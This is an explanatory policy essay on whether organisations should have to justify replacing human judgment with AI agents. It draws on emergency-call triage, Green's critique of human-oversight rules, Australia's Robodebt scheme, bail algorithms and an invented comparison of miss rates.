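# Should deployers have to justify replacing human judgment with AI agents?

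## What would a duty to justify automation ask, and of whom?

A justification duty requires an organisation to record why automating a decision is warranted before automating it. Canada imposes one form on federal departments, European and British law contain parts of it, and legal scholars have proposed much stricter versions. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the automated system, which is often not the one that built it.

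An ambulance service might receive more emergency calls than its staff can answer quickly. At present, a call handler asks each caller a series of questions and decides how urgent the problem is. The service would like an AI agent to question callers, weigh their answers and decide whether to send an ambulance. The service is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. Deciding who gets an ambulance is a *safety-relevant decision*, meaning one whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty or livelihood. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion delays help to someone who may be dying, while the opposite error ties up an ambulance that the next caller needs.

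The case is invented, but the pressures behind it are real. The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*, a public notice about a 2025 experiment, explains that patients' words do not always match how ill they are, and that call handlers have to judge quickly in distressing conversations. (The AI in that trial only learned from copies of recordings and did not affect anyone's care.) Staff shortages add to the pressure, as Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) noted. In *Survey*, Carey (December 2026) reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency-communications professionals surveyed said it should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

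### From advice to replacement

Several arrangements lie between a call handler working alone and an agent working alone. The mildest is for the AI to advise the handler, as it has on live calls at Seattle's fire department since December 2023. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes software from the Danish company Corti that listens to every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher a pop-up message when a call seems to suit a nurse-staffed phone line instead of an ambulance. The dispatcher decides, and faces no penalty for ignoring the message. Advice can still change decisions. The department's medical director credited the prompts with a jump in calls sent to the nurse line, an increase a spokesperson later put at 32%. The stakes were already clear in 2022, before the AI was introduced, when a retiree named Pamela Hogan was transferred to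 that line, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, never got care and died.

At the next step, the system drafts the decision and a person approves it. The agent would classify the call, but nothing would happen until the handler confirmed the classification. Clinicians at an English ambulance trust tried this arrangement for paperwork in a pilot due to end in February 2026. According to SECAmb's *AI pilot aims to improve efficiency and patient care*, software turned their phone conversations with patients into medical notes, which they had to check and approve.

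At the far end, the agent decides alone. New Orleans allows something close to this in limited circumstances, Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*. The agent takes a 911 call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car accident that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that accident. Any answer but yes returns the caller to the queue for a human. The agent tells callers who say yes that the service knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have new information but may otherwise hang up. The agency says the AI does not handle emergency calls and only directs them to dispatchers. Yet some callers will hang up without having spoken to a person, so the agent will have screened those calls alone.

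Engineers have drawn finer scales than this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines from a distance. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
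- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action.
- An observer can watch, and can press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to consult someone before each action. If that is right, an ambulance service cannot justify letting the agent decide alone merely by showing that it is able to, because someone chose that level of autonomy and can give reasons for the choice. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will drift into "meaningless rubber stamping", in which case a service could move from sign-off to full automation without anyone having decided on it. The user on their scale is, in this example,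 the call handler, and the caller, who has the most to lose, has no role on it.

### What the duty is not

Several other requirements look like a justification duty, and a deployer could meet every one of them without ever writing down why it automated.

A caller whom the agent turned away may ask for an explanation. A good one would describe how the system reached its result, for example that the caller mentioned no chest pain and the urgency score fell below a threshold. EU law has long required public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, so that people can challenge them and courts can review them, and *Reasoned A(I)dministration* examines how far that duty still works when the bodies rely on AI. But reasons for one outcome do not tell the caller why the service let software decide at all. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to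 Decision Subjects*, distinguish descriptive explanations, which describe how an outcome arose, from justifications, which give reasons why the system may rightly be used. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, drew a similar line in discussing EU data protection law. Either can exist without the other. A welfare agency might explain each refusal perfectly and have no good case for automating refusals. A system that reads medical images might be hard to explain case by case, while its overall record gives a hospital strong grounds to use it.

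Telling people that AI is involved is different from justifying its use. Seattle's 911 callers did not know about Corti's software for more than two years. A recorded message would have informed them, but it would not have settled whether the software should be giving prompts. It also would not have given callers much choice, since people call 911 because they have to, as the law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman.

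*Human oversight* means that a person reviews, approves or can override a system's outputs. When Seattle's council took up the matter in September 2026, fire chief Harold Scoggins confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision, and council member Rob Saka insisted that humans "must be in the loop" (KIRO 7, *‘Humans must be in the loop’*, 2026). These statements describe how the system runs, but they don't explain why dispatchers serve callers better with prompts than without them, or whether a busy dispatcher can catch the software's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would require a public agency to produce evidence on both points before going ahead.

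Certification, finally, applies to a product before it is sold. A certificate might show that triage software meets a standard of accuracy, and it would hold for every buyer, but buyers use the same product differently. Boston's emergency medical service has used Corti's AI to check the quality of calls, and Seattle lets it prompt dispatchers while the patient is still talking. A certificate would not settle whether either use is a good idea. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly argues that voluntary audits and model cards (documents that describe a model) give information about a system but do not answer the question "is this AI allowed to operate here, for this purpose". The main reason for placing the duty on deployers is that only they know enough about their own staff, callers and fallback arrangements to answer it.

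### Five choices that define a duty

Lawmakers who want a justification duty have to decide what triggers it, what the deployer must show, which alternative the automation is compared with, who reviews the reasons, and what happens if the reasons are poor. Two laws can use the same name for this duty and still differ on all five points.

A law might require justification only when a system decides alone. Seattle would then not have to justify its AI, because its dispatchers make the decisions. Canada's rule is far broader. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that "assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought" in a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. This includes a system that only writes a summary for an officer to read while deciding. It also includes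 a pilot whose outputs affect real people, but not a laboratory test on sample data. Software that applies an age limit written into a regulation is not covered, because applying the limit takes no judgment. Significant changes to an existing system, such as a change in the population it affects, trigger the duty again. Seattle's medical director has said that the next step is to turn on the AI for more serious calls, which would probably require a new assessment under the Canadian approach. The drawback of such a broad rule is that it requires paperwork for tools that change very little.

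Scoggins said Seattle uses the prompts because calls are rising fast and units are limited. The New Orleans agency cited tight budgets and unfilled posts. These are honest purposes, and a weak duty would accept them, but they don't establish that callers are better off, and Seattle's department had no outcome figures to share with the public. Green asks for much more. An agency would have to consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the task, given the consequences of an error. A trustworthy algorithm may do most of the deciding when little discretion is needed, but people should decide alone when much discretion is needed and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people keep the decision unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their choices. Ambulance triage is hard to classify this way because call handlers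 follow a protocol but must also notice what a frightened caller leaves out. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, prefer a fixed list: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

The **comparator** is the alternative against which the deployer judges the system, which may be its present staff, a better-resourced staff, or staff with AI assistance. The choice can decide the outcome, especially when the results are mixed. In Danish research, for example, Corti's software detected cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers but was more prone to false alarms. An agent will look better compared with an understaffed control room than with the one the service could have by spending the same money on people (Seattle pays Corti about $260,000 a year). Green makes the related point that an agency that rejects an algorithm need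 not leave things as they are.

A deployer's reasons could be reviewed only by the manager who signs them, or also by the public, a regulator or an elected body. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval first. Green takes this as a model for local government. Malgieri and Pasquale would have a licensing agency review the justification, but they would require it from the company that provides the AI, whereas a deployer's duty would require it from the ambulance service. Seattle's surveillance ordinance also requires review, but by June 2026 the city had not assessed the 911 software under it.

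**The consequence of poor reasons.** A deployer that gives poor reasons may face no consequence. In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department that AI on medical calls could carry bias into life-or-death decisions, and recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). After the memo became public, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported. At the other extreme, Malgieri and Pasquale's *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) proposed a presumption of unlawfulness, under which a high-risk system stays illegal until its developer has shown that it is fair, accurate and non-discriminatory.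 Between these extremes, the legal consequence can be publication, an order to revise or a fine. The feature to look for is a *power to refuse*, which means that someone other than the deployer has the authority to block a deployment whose justification is inadequate.

### Where the reasons go

Most laws that require anything of this kind require an *impact assessment*, a structured document, written before deployment, that sets out a system's purpose, expected effects, risks and safeguards. Canada's is a scored questionnaire. An impact assessment can require the deployer to explain why it wants to automate the decision, what alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, but many of the usual contents can be supplied without any such justification. Our ambulance service could describe its agent, report error rates for callers with different accents, name a responsible manager and set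 out how staff can override a decision, without explaining why the agent should take over from call handlers. Green found this gap in the rules of 2021. Several required agencies or vendors to test algorithms for accuracy and fairness, but none addressed whether the decision suited an algorithm or required a test of people and algorithm working together before deployment.

### The main positions

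Some people would require deployers to give written reasons but leave the decision with them, hoping that setting out a case will improve the choice or expose a bad one. Green would add outside approval, as would Malgieri and Pasquale. Others object that human decision-makers also make grave errors, and would put the same burden on an organisation that wants to keep them. Those who favour liability and monitoring would let deployers proceed, watch the results and hold them responsible for any harm; *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) contrasts such litigation with regulation that tries to prevent the harm beforehand. Some critics would ban certain uses, especially police facial recognition, because they think greater accuracy would not make them just. Several of these views can be combined. Green's scheme starts with bans and ends with a public decision, and Malgieri and Pasquale intend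 licensing to work alongside audits and lawsuits.

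## Why ask for reasons before automating, rather than rely on a human check?

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually require a person somewhere in the process. The case for requiring deployers to justify automation begins with the claim that this safeguard does not work. Green made that case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child protection.

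Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen state that officials must keep their discretion, so a judge or social worker may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other information.

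A rule against solely automated decisions is the easiest to evade, because an agency can add a clerk who approves everything. It also doesn't cover most of the systems people protest about, since courts and child-welfare offices already leave the final decision to a person. Some laws of this kind let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the decision has hurt them, and many won't know they can ask.

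### How well people oversee algorithms

The other two approaches depend on people being good at spotting a machine's mistakes, and most of the research that Green reviewed suggests they are not. *Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. Police in London, for instance, believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges err in the opposite direction, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning can raise people's trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their screening tool's errors.

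Part of the problem with human checks is the task itself. An agency often buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to pick out the cases it gets wrong. Judging an existing prediction is harder than making one, especially when the reviewer can't see how the system reached it.

Later research mostly supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review therefore seems to help most where the case for automating is weakest.

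People may also get worse at oversight over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. But an ambulance service that plans to fall back on its call handlers when an agent fails should ask how well they will handle calls after a year of watching it.

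The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and doubt that it will achieve much. Automation bias depends partly on how the deployer organises the work and motivates its staff, yet the awareness duty falls on the provider alone. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a decision means knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Their article suggests that legislatures gain little by telling reviewers to be careful, though it is a legal analysis and reports no new experiments.

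### Reassurance and blame

Green's second charge is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court worried that the risk-scoring tool COMPAS was biased and inaccurate, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning defeats itself, because there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough.

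Human oversight also gives an agency someone to blame when a system fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. But the detectives had not chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that requiring agencies to justify adopting a system would direct attention to the people who chose it.

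These examples are well chosen, but they don't show how often an oversight rule leads an agency to keep a system it would otherwise have dropped. Green's own remedy is open to the same charge, because a long written justification could reassure the public about a bad system as effectively as a human reviewer does, particularly if nobody outside the agency reads it critically.

### What an agency would have to show

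The written stage of Green's scheme has two questions, and the first is whether an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition and predictive policing.

For everything else, the answer turns on discretion and trustworthiness. Officials need discretion when a policy has conflicting aims and the cases are hard to classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests on the actual task show it to be accurate and fair, if the thing it predicts can be measured properly, and if outsiders can inspect its code, its training data and how it was developed. The standard rises with the harm that an error would do. Whether staff trust the algorithm is beside the point, since people often trust bad ones. Green combines the two considerations in a table, which comes to this:

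| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is not trustworthy enough | People make all or most of the decision. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision. | People make all or most of the decision. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |

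Green's article is very critical of government algorithms, but the lower-left cell covers cases where agencies should use them. Suppose a welfare agency wants software to calculate a pension from a formula in the statute. The calculation takes no judgment, and the agency can check the results against worked examples. If they match, the software should do the calculation, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

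Deciding whether to release a defendant before trial belongs in the right-hand column, because the judge has to weigh the risk of another crime against the defendant's liberty, and risk scores leave out much of what matters. The judge should still decide even if the score passes its tests, and should see the score only if it passes and experiments show that judges decide better with it. The record of judges overriding risk scores suggests that such an improvement would be hard to show.

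Those experiments address the second question, how to combine the algorithm with the people who will use it. Developers would first run quick, cheap laboratory tests in which members of the public use the algorithm, and try out remedies for any problems. One promising remedy is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Practitioners would then go through similar tests. The agency could launch the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could oversee it as expected. It would then have to keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green presumes that oversight will fail unless the agency shows otherwise.

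A small ambulance trust could not easily run this programme, and a laboratory cannot reproduce the twelfth hour of a night shift. But the programme requires the right evidence, because the software's accuracy alone is weak evidence of how well a service works when a tired person has seconds to accept or reject each classification.

### Does "needs discretion" still mark what machines cannot do?

Green's table describes algorithms as following predetermined rules and unable to adapt to unforeseen cases. That description was fair for risk scores but fits language models badly. If a current model is given a claimant's file and asked whether there was a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment, it can discuss a flooded road or a dying parent even if nobody listed either as an excuse. We can no longer conclude that software can't attempt a decision just because the decision depends on an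 open-ended standard.

Testing is still a problem, however, because experienced officers may disagree about what counts as a reasonable excuse, whereas a pension formula has a right answer. An agency could compare the model's decisions with those of a panel of officers, but that would measure agreement with the officers' habits, including the bad ones. Scale also makes mistakes worse, because one model can apply the same quirk to every claimant in the country, whereas quirks vary from officer to officer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises Australian officials on drafting legislation, lists a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short time as one of the risks of automation.

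Another reason to leave discretion to people is accountability. A legislature may want an accountable person to decide how to balance a child's safety against a family's privacy, even if a model would write a better memo on the subject. According to Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Senate committees examine whether a bill would let a system make "discretionary or evaluative" decisions, and separately whether the system would apply fixed criteria too rigidly. A language model might apply criteria flexibly enough to satisfy the committees and still make decisions they think a person should make.

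The discretion column therefore combines two questions that should be separated. One is whether a machine can apply an open-ended standard, which is now an empirical question and belongs with trustworthiness. The other is whether a person ought to answer for the judgment, and a deployer can't settle that political question with test results.

Some scholars would rule out far more than Green does. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict someone's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The standard example is a score for the risk of reoffending. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and tested a set of objections against each. Two of the objections are that an accurate prediction may not tell an official what would help,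 and that the data may record arrests when the concern is crime. They concluded that the objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them, so developers should have to show that such systems are not harmful.

Green thinks machine learning may be suitable for "pure prediction problems". If Wang and colleagues are right, few decisions about individuals are pure prediction problems, because officials must still weigh conflicting aims when they choose what to do with a prediction. Eight cases can't show that predictive systems for these decisions could never be justified, and officials who work without a score also make predictions, often poor ones. The argument is strongest as a reason to put predictive systems under a heavier burden of justification than software that calculates a pension. It doesn't cover every harmful system, since one of the worst failures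 of automated government involved a system that made no predictions.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported to the welfare agency with the tax office's annual figures. When the two differed, it raised debts automatically, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Previously, compliance officers had investigated such mismatches before deciding whether anyone owed money.

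The scheme's fault was that it divided a person's annual income evenly across the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other half while correctly reporting no income. The scheme would spread the tax office's annual figure of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, and the student would appear to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. Recipients could correct the figure, but they had to find the evidence themselves. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

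Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised on the scheme in 2014. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, a manager at Social Services told the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, in January 2015 that Social Services did not support the proposal because it was inaccurate and probably unlawful. A February briefing for the minister, reproduced in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, projected savings of A$1.2 billion and reported the advice that the law would have to change.

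The policy proposal that then went forward omitted that warning. The Royal Commission's report, as quoted by the blog North Coast Voices, called the proposal "a complete reversal of the legal position without explanation". The Commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, knew of the advice, a finding Morrison rejected.

ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reported that Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. In July 2023 the Royal Commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to the summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that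 Commissioner Catherine Holmes also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. HSF Kramer puts the government's total redress at A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in forgiven debt. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that legislation announced in September 2026 would make compensation for about 125,000 people tax-free.

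### Would written reasons have stopped it?

Human review of each debt would not have been enough on its own, because an officer who averaged the student's income as instructed would have reached the same wrong figure. Someone had to question the averaging rule before launch, and that is the main argument for asking for reasons then.

But officials did question the scheme in writing, and it still went ahead. The department that wanted the savings also wrote the proposal. If the law had required it only to record why automation was warranted, the department would probably have written another document like that proposal, which included the savings and left out the legal advice.

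Stricter rules about what a justification must contain would have made this harder. Green's trustworthiness test would have required the department to try averaging on old cases for which it already had payslips, and a few hundred cases would have exposed the error. Robodebt belongs in the upper-left cell of Green's table because calculating a debt takes little discretion, but the algorithm was not good enough to do it. If officials had been required to attach the legal advice, they would have had to either disclose the problem or lie about it on the record. Publishing the justification would have shown welfare lawyers what the scheme did before it reached their clients.

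Some officials might still have lied if they had been required to give reasons. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services who had raised concerns in January 2015, left the most important document, the 2014 legal advice, out of a response to its questions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to. A duty to give reasons would have improved the odds of stopping Robodebt, but only if it required evidence that someone outside the department could check.

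### What Australia has required since

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a public body to audit automated decisions, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations outright or in principle, iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. It has been slower to legislate. In its consultation paper *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of existing legislation that authorised automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a common framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

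The closest thing to a duty to justify automation is in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose current version took effect on 15 December 2025. Federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy AI that could cause more than insignificant harm or materially influence administrative decisions. They have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. Under the accompanying *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), agencies define the problem without mentioning AI, "briefly outline" alternatives that don't use it, and consider whether AI is a good fit by comparison. The guidance also warns that automating a decision under an Act generally needs express legislative authority, a point that would have stopped Robodebt if it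 had been addressed honestly.

However, an officer of the agency approves the assessment. The policy's section on *AI use case impact assessment* requires a board or senior executive to oversee a high-risk use. The agency must also report that use to the Digital Transformation Agency, but only once it has decided to deploy. Nobody outside the agency has the power to refuse the deployment. The policy might not apply to a second Robodebt, because *Appendix A* defines AI as a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and Robodebt matched records and did division. *Chapter 5* of a Senate committee report, published by the Parliament of Australia, notes more broadly that automated decision-making need not involve AI.

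From 10 December 2026, privacy law also requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs using personal information, HSF Kramer explains. Organisations don't have to give their reasons for automating those decisions.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go further. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments before automation, a general ban on automating discretionary judgments, a public register, and audits by the Ombudsman. The government is unlikely to support the bill while working on its own rules, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

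Meanwhile, Australia had removed another human check. On 1 November 2025, six weeks before the new AI policy took effect, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool began classifying how much home care older people need, and assessors who disagreed could not override it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Nobody had trialled the final algorithm before its launch, or consulted care providers and consumer advocates about removing the override. By June 2026 people had requested 989 reviews, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system, according to HelloCare (2026).

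Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers ruling on some of those requests upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59%. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad decision, so the algorithm's overall error rate must be lower than that. Still, the reviewers evidently caught mistakes, which is evidence against the claim that human checks are useless. The figures don't establish that assessors with an override would have caught the same mistakes at the time, but a trial before launch could have tested that.

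Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that the Senate had voted for a bill to restore the override. In August the Senate called for the tool's abolition. By September the government had conceded a limited fix, which covers only "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). This has all been an argument about the human check, and the government has yet to show that the algorithm classifies people's needs better than the assessors did.

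Welfare penalties raise the same difficulty. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department cited IT changes and better training, while advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

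## Compared with what, and should keeping a human need justifying too?

An organisation that leaves a decision to its staff rarely has to prove that they make it well. If it must give reasons only when it automates, the rule treats human judgment as the safe default. Waiting also looks harmless, because nobody has to account for the mistakes staff keep making while the organisation prepares its case. This is the main principled objection to requiring justification, and the best-known evidence for it comes from American bail hearings.

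### Judges against an algorithm

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will await trial in jail or at home. Some American jurisdictions consider only the risk that the defendant will flee, while others also consider the risk of another crime. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors built an algorithm to predict these risks from information judges already have, such as the defendant's record and current charge. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes their results in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023). Using the algorithm instead of judges could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

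These are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg's team partly avoided this problem by starting with defendants whom lenient judges had released. The algorithm picked the riskiest of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and the team compared the crime that remained under each.

The judges did badly with high-risk defendants. They released 48.5% of the people whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released failed to return to court. Sunstein attributes this to judges giving too much weight to the current charge, which leads them to underestimate the risk from defendants with alarming records and petty charges, and to overestimate it for those with clean records and serious charges. Two of Kleinberg's co-authors later found that judges were also more likely to release people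 who looked well groomed in their mugshots.

Human decisions also vary when they shouldn't, which Sunstein calls noise. One judge may release a defendant whom a colleague would jail, or decide differently on another day. Mullainathan, one of the bail study's authors, has written with a colleague that American criminal justice "routinely fails at its central mission". In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, though they can also encode discrimination from the data. The claim about noise is true of a risk score, which gives the same answer to the same facts, but it is less certain for an AI agent built on a language model, which may respond differently when a caller rephrases a sentence. A deployer would have to measure noise in both the agent's decisions and those of its staff.

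In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai extend the argument to government as a whole. They describe human decision-making as a kind of algorithm, prone to fatigue and prejudice and far from transparent. They argue that an agency should ask whether people or software would work better, without requiring the software to be perfect. Sunstein would apply ordinary cost-benefit tests, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). He told Thought Economics that when lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces bias and noise, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

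None of these writers would let agencies automate as they please. Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case, looking for "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". In their essay in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they add that the task needs precisely stated goals and up-to-date data. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese also considers legal risks and the risk that the public will not accept the system. Sunstein concedes that when algorithms outperform people, the margin is usually modest, and that people may know local facts that the software lacks. A call handler, for instance, may know that a football match has blocked the main road. These writers would therefore have much less objection to a duty to justify automation if it compared software with the staff it would replace rather than with an ideal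 official.

### The ambulance service does the sums

The choice of comparator can reverse the result. In an invented example, the ambulance service takes 100,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 are life-threatening. A "miss" is a life-threatening call that the service classifies as less urgent.

| Who classifies the calls | Share of emergencies missed | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, as now | 8% | 160 |
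| Agent alone | 5% | 100 |
| Agent alone, in a year with a faulty update | 5%, rising to 15% for three weeks | about 112 |
| Staff assisted by the agent | 4% | 80 |

About 115 life-threatening calls arrive in any three weeks. If a faulty update makes the agent miss ten more in every hundred and takes three weeks to fix, the agent will miss about 12 more of these calls.

The agent passes if automation only has to be better than the present arrangement, since it has 48 fewer misses even in the year of the bad update. It fails if there must also be no better alternative available, because assisted staff would miss only 80. The faulty update might mislead them too, but even with the same 12 extra misses they would do better than the agent alone. Europe's legal test of necessity is closer to the second rule.

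If the service spends six months preparing its case for the agent, it misses about 24 emergencies that the agent would have caught, half of the yearly 48. If it delays the assisted arrangement for as long, it misses about 40 that the arrangement would have caught. Sunstein and the others are right that a slow review can hurt people, and so can a refusal that leaves the staff working unaided.

But the service cannot assume the 4% this ranking depends on. As the previous section noted, people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. If call handlers ignored good advice to the same extent, assisted staff would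 miss nearly as many emergencies as unassisted staff, and the agent alone would be the best choice. The service needs to test all three arrangements.

It also needs to count false alarms. If the agent wrongly treated 1% of the other 98,000 calls as emergencies, it would send 980 unnecessary ambulances a year.

### Why the burden might still be heavier for automation

Delay causes the 24 missed emergencies only if the agent is as good as the service believes. Suppose the agent might instead miss 12% of emergencies, or 240 a year, and that a six-month review would reveal this. Launching immediately prevents 24 missed emergencies if the agent is good and adds 40 if it is bad. On average, an immediate launch reduces missed emergencies only if the service is more than about 63% sure that the agent is good.

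That calculation assumes the service can go back to its old arrangement as soon as it learns that the agent is bad. If it has let its call handlers go and needs another year to rebuild the team, the bad agent causes 120 extra misses in all, and the service would have to be more than 83% sure before launching. When automation is hard to reverse, there is therefore good reason to ask for more evidence from an organisation that wants to automate than from one that wants to carry on as it is.

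Companies have already found staff cuts hard to undo. Meta explored shrinking some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered, according to Stan (2026) in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. Klaric (2026) noted in *The Pulse* that the reversal did not restore morale. Hale (2026) warned in *'Their relationship with the company could be permanently altered'* that rehiring can also be expensive. An emergency control room would also have to keep callers safe while its new recruits learned the job.

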